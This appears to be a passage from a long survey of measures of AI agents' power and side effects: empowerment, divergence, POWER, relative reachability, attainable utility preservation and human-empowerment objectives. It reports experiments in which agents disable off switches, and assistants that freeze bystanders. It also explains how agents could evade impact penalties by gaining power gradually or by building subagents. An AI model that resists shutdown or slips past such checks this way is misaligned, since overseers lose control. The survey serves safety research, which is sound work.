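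Its name comes from data compression. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe an engineer who must design one code for data that could come from any of several sources. A code designed for the distribution $Q$ uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ extra bits on average, called its redundancy, when the data follow $P$. The smallest worst-case redundancy that any code can achieve across the sources equals the capacity of the channel from sources to data. In a measure of power, actions replace the sources and the baseline replaces the code.

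The first of the proof's two parts shows that for every baseline $Q$, some action diverges from $Q$ by at least the capacity $C$. Let $p^*$ be the action probabilities that achieve capacity, and let $\bar P^*$ be the average outcome distribution under $p^*$. By the identity, the average divergence from $Q$ under $p^*$ is $C + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar P^*\,\|\,Q)$, which is at least $C$. The largest divergence is at least as large as this average.

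No action diverges from the baseline $\bar P^*$ by more than $C$. If one did, giving that action slightly more probability would increase the mutual information, which is impossible because $p^*$ achieves the maximum. Every action with positive probability under $p^*$ diverges from $\bar P^*$ by exactly $C$. In the button example, the best baseline is an even chance of a blackout, and pressing and not pressing each diverge from it by 1 bit. Eysenbach and colleagues compare finding the best baseline to choosing a site for a facility so that the farthest customer is as near as possible. Capacity is like the radius of the smallest circle that contains all the customers, though KL divergence is not a true distance.

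An evaluator therefore cannot choose a baseline from which every action of a high-capacity agent has a small divergence. If an agent can reliably bring about any of 1024 outcomes, then whatever the baseline, at least one of its actions diverges from it by 10 bits or more.

*Hierarchical Universal Coding* (Feder and Merhav, 1998) describes a stronger version of the theorem, in which capacity is essentially a lower bound on divergence for most sources as well as the worst. For example, an agent that can bring about any of a million outcomes with certainty has a capacity of 19.9 bits. An action diverges little only if the baseline gives its outcome a high probability, and a baseline's probabilities add up to 1, so at most one outcome in 1024 can lie within 9.9 bits of any given baseline. The stronger version tells us little about an agent with few options, such as the one with the button, because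 one of its two actions hardly diverges at all.

If no permitted action diverges from the baseline by more than $K$ bits, the capacity of the permitted actions is at most $K$ bits, and the same holds for whole policies. Cohen and colleagues gave one of their language-model agents a budget of 10 nats of divergence per episode, which allows a free choice among at most about 22,000 distinguishable outcomes. Even a limit of 10 bits on the divergence of outcomes would permit pressing the button.

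The theorem concerns what an agent could do, so it does not help a divergence measure detect power that an agent never uses. A large divergence also does not imply a large capacity. For example, a machine that can only cut off the electricity has a capacity of zero and a divergence of 10 bits.

### Goals that nobody knows in advance

Eysenbach and colleagues apply the theorem to whole policies, with the states that the agent visits as the outcome. In their main result, an agent starts with some distribution over visited states, and an adversary then chooses its reward function. The agent adapts, and its loss is the reward it still misses plus the KL divergence between its new distribution and its old one. With the best starting distribution, the worst-case loss equals the capacity. The adversary can make the rewards so large that missing any of them would add more to the loss than changing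 the distribution, so the agent has to adapt completely and its loss is the divergence.

Capacity therefore represents how far an agent may have to move from the best all-purpose starting point when it receives a new goal. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the model of adaptation is idealised, because the agent moves directly from one distribution of visits to another without exploring or collecting data.

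Under a mild condition, the distribution that achieves capacity uses no more policies than there are states, so the capacity calculation can leave out many policies that are each best for some reward. With ten states and five actions, the distribution would use at most ten policies, although up to 9.8 million may each be best for some reward.

An agent can therefore gain a harmful new ability without any increase in capacity. Suppose one button sends a parcel to Leeds and another sends it to York, and with either button one parcel in ten goes missing. The capacity is 0.9 bits. Now add a third button that loses half of all parcels and splits the rest evenly between the two cities. The agent can now raise the rate of loss, which no combination of the first two buttons could do, but the capacity is still 0.9 bits. Pressing the first two buttons equally often achieves this capacity, and the average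 outcome is then 45 per cent Leeds, 45 per cent York and 10 per cent missing. A new action raises the capacity only if it diverges from that average by more than the existing capacity, and the third button diverges by only 0.74 bits.

A divergence measure with that average as its baseline would not help much either, because it would give a smaller value to pressing the third button than to sending a parcel to the right city.

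### The button and the lamp

Amodei and colleagues discuss penalizing empowerment to keep an agent out of positions where it could easily do damage. For example, a cleaning robot should keep a full bucket out of any room where a spill would ruin the equipment, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. A divergence measure may change little when the bucket arrives, while the robot's capacity can increase immediately. But they raise three objections to the penalty. The first is that a button that cuts power to a million houses can have an enormous effect, but the choice of whether to press it counts for only 1 bit.

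Neither divergence nor capacity measures the size of an effect, because both depend only on probabilities. If a single lamp replaced the million houses and also had a 1 in 1024 chance of going out without the agent, the capacity would still be 1 bit, pressing would still diverge by 10 bits, and not pressing would still diverge by 0.0014 bits.

The number of houses can affect the divergence if the baseline treats their power failures as independent. If each of a million houses has a 1 in 1024 chance of losing power, a complete blackout diverges from the baseline by 10 million bits. A million separate lamps with the same chance of going out would give the same figure, because divergence measures how unlikely a result is under the baseline, not how much harm it does. Keeping every house supplied would also diverge, by about 1,410 bits, because the baseline expects about 977 houses to lose power.

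To count the houses for more than the lamp, a measure needs a distance between outcomes or a value for each outcome. One simple distance is the change in the expected number of buildings without power. Pressing the button raises this number by about 999,000, while the lamp doesn't affect it. This distance still counts a hospital the same as an empty house, which is a reason to weight outcomes by their value.

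### The scribe and the vase

Amodei and colleagues' second objection is that an agent's empowerment is as high as it can be when a person writes down whatever it does, even if the notes have no further effect. Suppose the agent can flash any of 1024 meaningless patterns on a screen and a scribe copies each one into a notebook. If the notebook is part of the outcome, the agent's capacity is 10 bits, ten times that of the agent with the button.

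This objection also applies to KL divergence. By the theorem, whatever the baseline, at least one pattern diverges from it by 10 bits or more. If the notebook would certainly be blank without the agent, every pattern has infinite divergence. Total variation is slightly better because it cannot exceed 1, but it still gives a pattern in the notebook a score of 1 and a blackout a score of 0.999.

Leaving the notebook out of the description of the outcome solves the problem equally well for capacity and divergence. Whether this is safe depends on who reads the notes. If a manager carries out every instruction in the notebook, the agent has real power through the scribe, so an evaluator who ignores the notebook must at least include the manager's actions in that description.

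The third objection is that an agent penalised for empowerment may destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. While the vase is intact, the agent can break it or leave it, which gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment. Breaking the vase removes that choice and lowers the penalty. The incentive also depends on the horizon. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* points out that empowerment is discontinuously sensitive to the horizon. If the agent needs three steps to reach the vase and break it, the option adds nothing to empowerment at a horizon of two steps but can add a full bit at three.

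A divergence measure avoids this objection if the vase would probably survive in the baseline. If the vase has a 1 in 1024 chance of breaking without the agent, smashing it gives a divergence of 10 bits, and leaving it alone gives 0.0014 bits. But the measure avoids the objection only because it gives no weight to unused options, so it would also miss the danger of the bucket.

Adding the two penalties doesn't always solve the problem. With the stepwise inaction baseline, smashing the vase adds 10 bits to the divergence penalty once but takes 1 bit off the empowerment penalty at every later step. If the penalties have equal weight and later steps count fully, the agent lowers its total penalty by smashing the vase when more than ten steps remain. With a baseline of inaction throughout, the broken vase adds about 10 bits at every step, so smashing it raises the total.

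Penalising only reductions in empowerment would remove the reward for smashing the vase, but Krakovna and colleagues note that it would miss other damage. If an agent took the sushi off the conveyor belt in their example and put a vase there to be destroyed, the agent's empowerment might not change.

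## Change in what an agent could achieve

A divergence penalty misses the danger of the cleaning robot's full bucket, while an empowerment penalty can reward smashing vases. Several measures try to avoid both problems by comparing what an agent could achieve after an action with what it could have achieved under the baseline.

### POWER, an average over goals

These comparisons usually rely on attainable utility, the best expected reward an agent could obtain from a state for a given reward function. The reward function stands for a goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues average attainable utility over many goals and call the result POWER:

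$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the attainable utility of state $s$ for the reward function $R$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction turns a discounted total into an average per step.

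Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 0.5, the average reward. An agent that can choose between two states at every step has a POWER of 0.67, because the larger of two such rewards averages two-thirds. A free choice among $k$ states at every step gives $k/(k+1)$. With the same two states, if the agent can stay in the first but must return immediately after each visit to the second, its POWER in the first state is 0.59 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

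POWER needs no baseline or fixed horizon. Unlike empowerment, it changes smoothly from state to state. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and two states lead to each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$, or 0.01 if $\gamma$ is 0.99.

POWER's scale has drawbacks. Going from 9 options to 99 raises POWER only from 0.9 to 0.99, while empowerment roughly doubles, from about 3.2 to 6.6 bits. An agent with no choices also scores well above zero. Oberman requires a power measure to track an agent's ability to change outcomes (steering) rather than how valuable the reachable outcomes already are (luck). POWER does not meet this condition, because an agent stuck in one state would have a POWER of 0.95 if every reward lay between 0.9 and 1.

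The distribution over goals can also reverse a ranking. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal in the distribution is to be in one particular state, that state has the highest possible POWER, even if it is a dead end, such as being switched off.

### How far POWER depends on the model

Critics and defenders of POWER disagree about how much it depends on the modeller's choice of MDP. A chatbot can be modelled as an MDP in which the state is the whole text of the conversation so far and the conversation never ends. Every message then leads to a new state, and every state has the same number of possible continuations. With independent random rewards, all states have the same POWER, including one in which the chatbot has just talked a customer into revealing a bank password. A model that included bank accounts and an operator who could end the conversation would give different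 values.

Defenders answer that once engineers have decided what an agent observes and which actions it can take, the world determines the rest of the model. They add that equal values are correct for the pure text model, because nothing in it can expand or restrict the agent's ability to write text. Critics reply that the choice of observations and actions is itself subjective.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room where it chooses between two states at every step. If shutdown is a single state, its POWER is 0.5 and the room's is 0.67. Now suppose the agent can choose which of nine messages to leave on its screen as it shuts down. If the model treats these as nine different final states, shutdown has a POWER of 0.9 and appears to be the more powerful option. This result depends on counting the messages as different outcomes, and facts about the machine don't settle whether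 they should be counted that way. Empowerment has the same weakness, since a choice among nine messages counts as 3.17 bits.

### Options lost and options gained

A penalty on any fall in empowerment below its baseline value would miss a swap of some reachable states for others, as in Krakovna and colleagues' sushi and vase example. Suppose a delivery robot could reach any of eight rooms under the baseline, but it permanently locks four of them and opens four new ones. Its empowerment is 3 bits either way, so the penalty is zero, even though the robot can no longer reach half of the original rooms. With independent random rewards, a penalty on lost POWER could also miss the swap, because the average over rewards doesn't depend on which states the robot can reach.

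Relative reachability avoids this by comparing the states one at a time. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With a discount factor $\gamma_r$ of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and an unreachable state has a reachability of 0. With no discount, reachability is the probability of ever getting there. If $s$ is the current state and $s'$ the baseline state, relative reachability is the average loss over all states in the set $\mathcal S$:

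$$d_{\mathrm{RR}}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

In the robot example, four of the twelve rooms have become unreachable, so the undiscounted penalty is 4/12, or about 0.33. The four new rooms do not reduce it.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in a world where a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box right and can push it back later. The agent earned 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move. With no further penalty, it took the shortest route.

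A penalty for making the baseline state hard to return to did not help. Even on the safer route, the agent ends up on the other side of the box after pushing it back, so it can never fully restore the starting position. Both routes therefore received the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter one. Relative reachability gave near-perfect behaviour with the starting-state, inaction and stepwise baselines, because pushing the box into the corner puts many more states out of reach than the safer route does.

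The penalty grows much more slowly than the damage. Suppose a room contains a hundred vases, and the state records only which of them are intact. Breaking one vase makes half the combinations unreachable, for an undiscounted penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second adds 0.25, and breaking all hundred brings the total to just under 1. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. They also concede that the exact measure is impractical beyond small grid worlds. It compares every pair of states, and a world with a million states has a trillion pairs.

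### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues imagine designers who give a factory robot a faulty goal and correct it later. The correction is useless if the robot has already broken the equipment. Ideally, the robot would preserve its ability to pursue the right goal, but nobody has yet managed to specify that goal. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) makes the robot preserve its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals instead, in the hope that this will protect the right one too. The robot's reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

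$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the attainable utility for auxiliary goal $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ now, $\varnothing$ is doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing at the present step only (the stepwise inaction baseline). Dividing by the total attainable utility makes the penalty roughly independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

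AUP adds up the absolute difference for each goal, so gains cannot cancel losses. If an action changes the attainable utilities of two goals from 10 and 2 to 2 and 10, their average stays the same, but the scaled penalty is 16/12, or 1.33. Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP in which each goal is to reach one particular state and only decreases count.

### Why increases matter

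Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for increases in what it can achieve as well as decreases. To show why, they give the example of an agent that will be shut down unless it acts. Once shut down, it can achieve nothing, so disabling the off switch raises its attainable utilities above the baseline. A penalty that covers only decreases would be zero in this case.

Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this in a small world where an off switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal. When the baseline was inaction throughout the episode, agents penalized only for decreases disabled the switch, whether the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility. Agents penalized for change in either direction did not. When the baseline was the starting state, no agent disabled the switch, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to the fact that disabling it is irreversible. The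 pattern may depend on how the world represents interruption, because it did not appear in another test world where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

Turner and colleagues compared versions of AUP in five grid worlds. To pass, the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. By default, each trial used 30 auxiliary reward functions that gave every state a random number between 0 and 1.

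| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, model-free | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction throughout | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
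| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The model-free agent learned by trial and error and compared acting with doing nothing for a single step, which hides most of the effect of disabling the switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal earns 1 for every step the agent stays on, and $\gamma$ is 0.996, as in the experiment. Disabling the switch now gives an attainable utility of 250, and doing nothing for one step gives 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1 instead of 250. The successful AUP agent had a perfect model of the world and could forecast the result of staying idle for several more steps, so it compared being on with being off.

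The model-free agent left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1, and at those weights it stopped finishing tasks. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every attainable utility to zero. This makes the scaled penalty exactly 1, so the agent's net reward for reaching the goal is $1-\lambda$.

Just five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects in the crate world. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal correlates with the ability to achieve others. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner gave the intuition that a dead agent cannot achieve any goal and a faster agent can achieve most goals better.

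These results support AUP's baseline and its use of absolute change more than they support its use of random goals instead of reachability. The version of relative reachability in the table used a baseline of inaction throughout and counted only decreases in reachability. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used AUP's design choices.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing absolute change discourages useful improvements as well as dangerous ones. Absolute change also combines increases and decreases in attainable utility. Someone measuring power would want to report these separately, since increases suggest that the agent is gaining power and decreases suggest that it is losing power or doing damage.

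### Keeping future tasks possible

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar measure from the simpler idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for being able to complete a randomly chosen future task, such as reaching a particular state.

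On its own, this reward encourages interference, because an agent can keep more tasks possible by taking food away from someone who is about to eat it. The remedy is to count a task only as far as it would also be possible under the baseline. In a deterministic world, if the agent needs $n$ steps to complete the task from where it is and $n'$ steps from the baseline state, the task contributes

$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$$

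Saving the food then earns nothing, because nobody could use it under the baseline and $n'$ is infinite. In deterministic worlds, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

In one test, agents collected coins in a puzzle where they could trap boxes against walls. With two boxes, the future-task agent caused no side effects, while an agent without the extra reward caused two per episode. An agent rewarded for being able to return to the starting state also caused two, because collecting a coin is irreversible and forfeits that reward regardless of side effects. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent using a neural-network approximation averaged 1.04 side effects, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

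Krakovna and colleagues run the baseline from the start of the episode. Unlike the stepwise baseline, this gives the agent that goes out shopping a reason to close the front door behind it. However, the equivalence with relative reachability suggests that this choice would bring back offsetting in the Vase world, where discounted relative reachability failed with the same baseline.

Some worlds have no "do nothing" action to use as the default. In the AXRP interview, Turner suggested that the default policy in a simple world could be to move greedily towards the states with the most POWER. That would work where the main danger is breaking things. In the real world, such a policy would accumulate money and other resources, so an agent that did the same would not diverge from the default.

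### SafeLife

These grid worlds are tiny and offer only a few ways to do harm. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which a dead cell on a grid comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three. The agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect its score, but they are fragile and often lie in its way.

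The side-effect score measures how far the final green patterns diverge from those in a run without the agent. Small disturbances can grow chaotically, so Wainwright and Eckersley compare average cell densities over 1,000 steps after each run instead of two single states. The distance between two patterns of densities is the smallest total change that turns one into the other, where moving a cell one square counts as 0.20, moving it five squares as 0.76, and creating or removing it as 1. Wainwright and Eckersley reserve this score for testing, because an agent trained on it might learn to protect only green cells.

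In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained AUP agents in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. They first used 100,000 steps of random exploration to train a neural network to compress the agent's view into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, the agent learned to estimate its attainable utility for this goal. It then trained on the actual task with the AUP penalty, which has no term for green cells. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

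| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

A cruder method penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. With this penalty, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP in the second and fourth tasks, where little changes unless the agent changes it. But it always earned less reward than with AUP, and it usually earned none when new cells appeared at random. AUP's advantage is therefore clearest in environments that change on their own.

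The choice of auxiliary goal also mattered. When Turner and colleagues replaced the learned number with a random combination of what the agent saw, side effects fell by about half in the task with random growth but only slightly in the others. Extra auxiliary goals had improved results in the small grid worlds, but using four or eight did not bring a similar improvement here. The agent stopped moving when the penalty was heavy enough.

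The agents were also tested on the levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time. SafeLife 1.0 has no other agents to overpower and no off switch to disable, so the results show that AUP can limit damage but don't show whether it can limit power.

### Gaining power in small steps

Dividing the AUP penalty by current attainable utility creates a loophole. Suppose an agent's total attainable utility is 1 and would stay at 1 if it did nothing. An action that raises the total to 100 in one jump incurs a scaled penalty of $(100-1)/1 = 99$. If the agent instead raises the total by 1% at a time, each step costs only 0.01, because the scale grows along with the total. It needs 463 steps, which cost 4.63 altogether. With ever smaller steps, the cost approaches

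$$\int_1^{100}\frac{dA}{A} = \ln 100 \approx 4.6$$

where $A$ is the total attainable utility. With a fixed scale, the penalty would be 99 by either route, so the loophole comes from rescaling at every step. The rescaling also makes sudden losses cheap. Destroying everything the agent could achieve, however much that was, costs no more than 1.

The numbers in this example are assumed. If the agent could foresee all its later gains, its attainable utility would already include much of their value at the start. The penalty might still be ineffective, because acting now might look little better than acting one step later, as it did to the model-free agent with the off switch.

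The loophole weakens a practical proposal for choosing $\lambda$. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it until the agent does something useful. This should be safe if a catastrophic plan always incurs a much larger penalty than a useful one, but a catastrophic plan may avoid the larger penalty by gaining power gradually.

By 2021, Turner had another reason for doubt, predicting in the AXRP interview that competing developers would each be tempted to allow their systems a little more impact, and that some would allow too much. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, states that it does not offer a method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

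### Acting through another agent

An agent may also evade the penalty by building a second agent, or subagent, to act for it, as *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains. AUP measures only what the original agent could achieve. If the agent builds a subagent to carry out its task and then does nothing, its behaviour at each later step matches the stepwise inaction baseline, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does. The same is true of relative reachability with this baseline.

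The subagent could also keep the original agent's measured abilities constant. In the essay's example, the auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button, so attainable utility depends on the agent's distance from the button. The subagent could hold the agent at the right distance while gaining any amount of power itself.

One reply is that building a powerful subagent should itself change attainable utility enough to incur a large penalty. But the agent would incur that penalty only once, while the subagent might keep working indefinitely. The agent might also build the subagent in small steps.

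A baseline in which the agent never acts is a better defence, because the subagent does not exist in the baseline world. With this baseline, a distance defined by the state of the world, such as relative reachability, captures what the subagent has changed. A penalty on the agent's own abilities still works against losses of power but largely fails against gains, which matter more here. However, changing the baseline can bring back offsetting.

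Other proposals redefine "doing nothing", for example as a pause in which no time passes. An evaluator could also count an agent and everything it has built as a single agent, but would have to know what the agent had built.

### Recent uses

Researchers still use these measures, though seldom to measure power. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines the stepwise inaction baseline with a penalty on decreases only. That combination failed the off-switch test in the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, so a method that uses it needs another way to prevent the agent from resisting shutdown.

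*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a version of AUP a more limited role. It ranks five objectives so that a lower one matters only when the agent has done as well as it can on those above. The AUP term comes fourth, just above the assigned task. Deference to people and continued access to the off switch are separate objectives that rank higher, so the design does not depend on AUP alone to protect the switch.

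*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces attainable utilities with scores from weaker overseer models. In one text adventure, this method cut ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent with similar reward.

Reversibility is now also used in practice to check the actions of language-model agents. *POLAR* (2026) scores each proposed use of a software tool by whether later actions could reverse it or compensate for it. An action with an exact inverse can score highly, one that can only be partly compensated for scores lower, and an irreversible one scores zero. Permanently deleting one file therefore scores the same as permanently deleting a million. The penalty that failed in the Box world had a similar problem. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which cites relative reachability as a precedent, proposes a standard way to declare in advance how reversible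 each tool's actions are.

Both *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) point out that AUP and related measures concern the agent's own options. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised the same problem with Turner: a broken vase seems bad because its owner can no longer use it, not because the robot can't. Turner answered that what a person could do is much harder to specify than what a robot could do, and added that if people can still correct the robot and it can still do what they want, their loss is limited. But an agent that locks the staff out of an office may take away their options without losing any of its own.

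## Measuring the power that people keep

An evaluator can directly detect a loss like that of the locked-out staff by calculating what people can do and how an agent's behaviour changes that. Research on this quantity originally aimed to give machines the objective of increasing it.

### Assistants that raise a person's empowerment

The Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself. To apply these laws, a robot must interpret words like "harm", which even lawyers disagree about. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) therefore replace each law with a channel capacity that the robot can calculate.

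| Asimov's law | Channel | Behaviour that a high capacity should encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Protect people | From the person's actions to the person's sensors | Keeping the person able to act |
| Obey people | From the person's actions to the robot's sensors | Staying within the person's influence and responding predictably |
| Preserve yourself | From the robot's actions to the robot's sensors | Staying in working order |

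In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but cannot harm a robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. This effect is strong only when the person is near the beam. If the robot stands right beside the person, it gets in the way and the person's empowerment falls.

A robot that maximised only its own empowerment would tend to avoid people, because they are hard to predict and can switch it off. Salge and Polani describe a computer game in which a companion character avoided the player's line of fire. Its model of the player gave every action the same probability, including shooting the companion. Once the designers built in the assumption that the player would never kill it, the companion was less likely to flee. Salge and Polani treat the three capacities as secondary to the robot's job and do not intend them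 as a complete ethics.

Later researchers trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which they usually approximated. *AvE* (2020), by Yuqing Du and colleagues, tested this on Lunar Lander, a game in which a person and an AI jointly steer a spacecraft. The AI earned a bonus for states from which the craft could end up in varied places. The researchers calculated it by simulating ten random continuations from each state and taking the variance of the final positions. They expected the bonus to favour stable states, where the player can control the craft more easily.

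Variance is quick to compute, but it can rank situations differently from capacity. Suppose a pilot can choose between two landing spots 10 metres apart. If the pilot chooses at random, the variance of the landing position is 25 square metres, and the capacity is 1 bit. With eleven spots spaced one metre apart over the same distance, the variance falls to 10 square metres, but the capacity rises to 3.46 bits. Random gusts of wind would also raise the variance without giving the pilot any more control.

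### Cannell's case and Byrnes's objections

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues that human empowerment should be the main long-term goal of a powerful AI. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2022) disputes this in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, which includes Cannell's replies.

Cannell argues that aiming an AI directly at what people will value in the distant future is difficult. Errors accumulate over time, and an AI that picks the plan with the best predicted result will tend to pick one whose result it has overestimated. But people can pursue almost any long-term aim better if they have more options, so an AI that empowers people now serves their later aims without having to know what those aims are. People use the same reasoning to predict that AI systems will seek power.

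Byrnes objects that people want power so that they can "cash in" on it for friendship, beauty, fun and other things they value for their own sake, which uses up some of that power. An AI that always aims to make people powerful later has a reason to stop them from using their power now, and to change them so they no longer want to. Byrnes also doubts that human feelings would survive where they stopped being useful. If automated contracts coordinated people better than trust does, the AI could make people more powerful by introducing the contracts and removing the feeling of trust.

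Cannell replies that the goal can be tied to a date. If an AI's goal is to maximise people's empowerment in 2048, how they use that power in 2049 does not affect the goal. Byrnes accepts that this avoids the problem of people never being allowed to spend their power. But before 2048, the AI would still gain by making people save more and want less. To address this, Cannell would have the AI learn people's short-term wants directly and use a conservative definition of the humanity it is supposed to empower, so that it cannot succeed by changing people into something else. These additions bring back some of the work of learning human values that the proposal was meant to avoid. Byrnes suspects that, with good enough additions, the empowerment goal would become unnecessary or harmful.

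The objection is less serious for a measure than for an objective, but it affects how to interpret the numbers. A couple who spend their savings on a wedding have fewer options afterwards, although nobody has taken anything from them. A fall in human power therefore does not by itself show that an AI caused harm.

### When helping one person costs another

An assistant can also disempower someone else by empowering its user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens in small simulated worlds. Each world is a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes, an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, earn a point for reaching it and then get a new goal elsewhere.

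The researchers trained two kinds of assistant by reinforcement learning. One maximised the user's three-step empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Neither received any reward for helping the bystander. After training, the researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been beside a reference assistant that acted at random:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

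Here $J_B(\pi)$ is the bystander's discounted total empowerment over an episode when the assistant follows policy $\pi$. The trained policy is $\pi_A$ and the random one is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. Empowerment here is the mutual information for given action probabilities, without the usual maximisation.

Yang and colleagues prefer this measure to relative reachability because a person can reach a place even when their own actions have no influence on where they go. For example, a passenger may visit the whole city with a driver who chooses every destination.

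The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment. Each figure comes from 100 randomly generated layouts and has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

| What the assistant could do | Assistant maximised the user's empowerment | Assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
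| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference in the last row is by far the clearest result. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and stopped them by freezing the bystander for three steps at a time. The other assistant had less to gain from freezing the bystander because the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random.

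The researchers also examined the layouts with the largest losses. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another used boxes to create a narrow gap and then stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user.

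The lower percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the definition counts any positive $D_B$, however small. An assistant that affected the bystander only by luck would therefore do worse than the random one in about half of the layouts. The difference between 27 and 96 per cent is hard to explain by luck, since the layouts were the same.

The estimates may also miss some of the harm. To estimate the bystander's empowerment in a given state, the researchers fixed the bystander's first action, simulated random moves by everyone else, including the assistant, and recorded where the bystander ended up. This method captures the effect of a box that blocks the bystander, but not the effect of an assistant's policy of stepping in the way whenever the bystander approaches.

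One remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment too. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, where people had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In those 106, an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward, but the user earned less. The method also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, and someone has to decide how much each person's power counts.

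### Counting the goals a person could attain

All these assistants measure a person's influence without considering whether it is useful to that person. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) instead counts the goals that the person could attain. A goal is any set of states that someone might want the world to be in. For each goal on a list of candidates, the AI works out how likely the person would be to reach it if they pursued it. The AI does not try to find out which goal the person actually has.

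The version in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* defines the person's ability to attain goal $g$ from state $s$ step by step:

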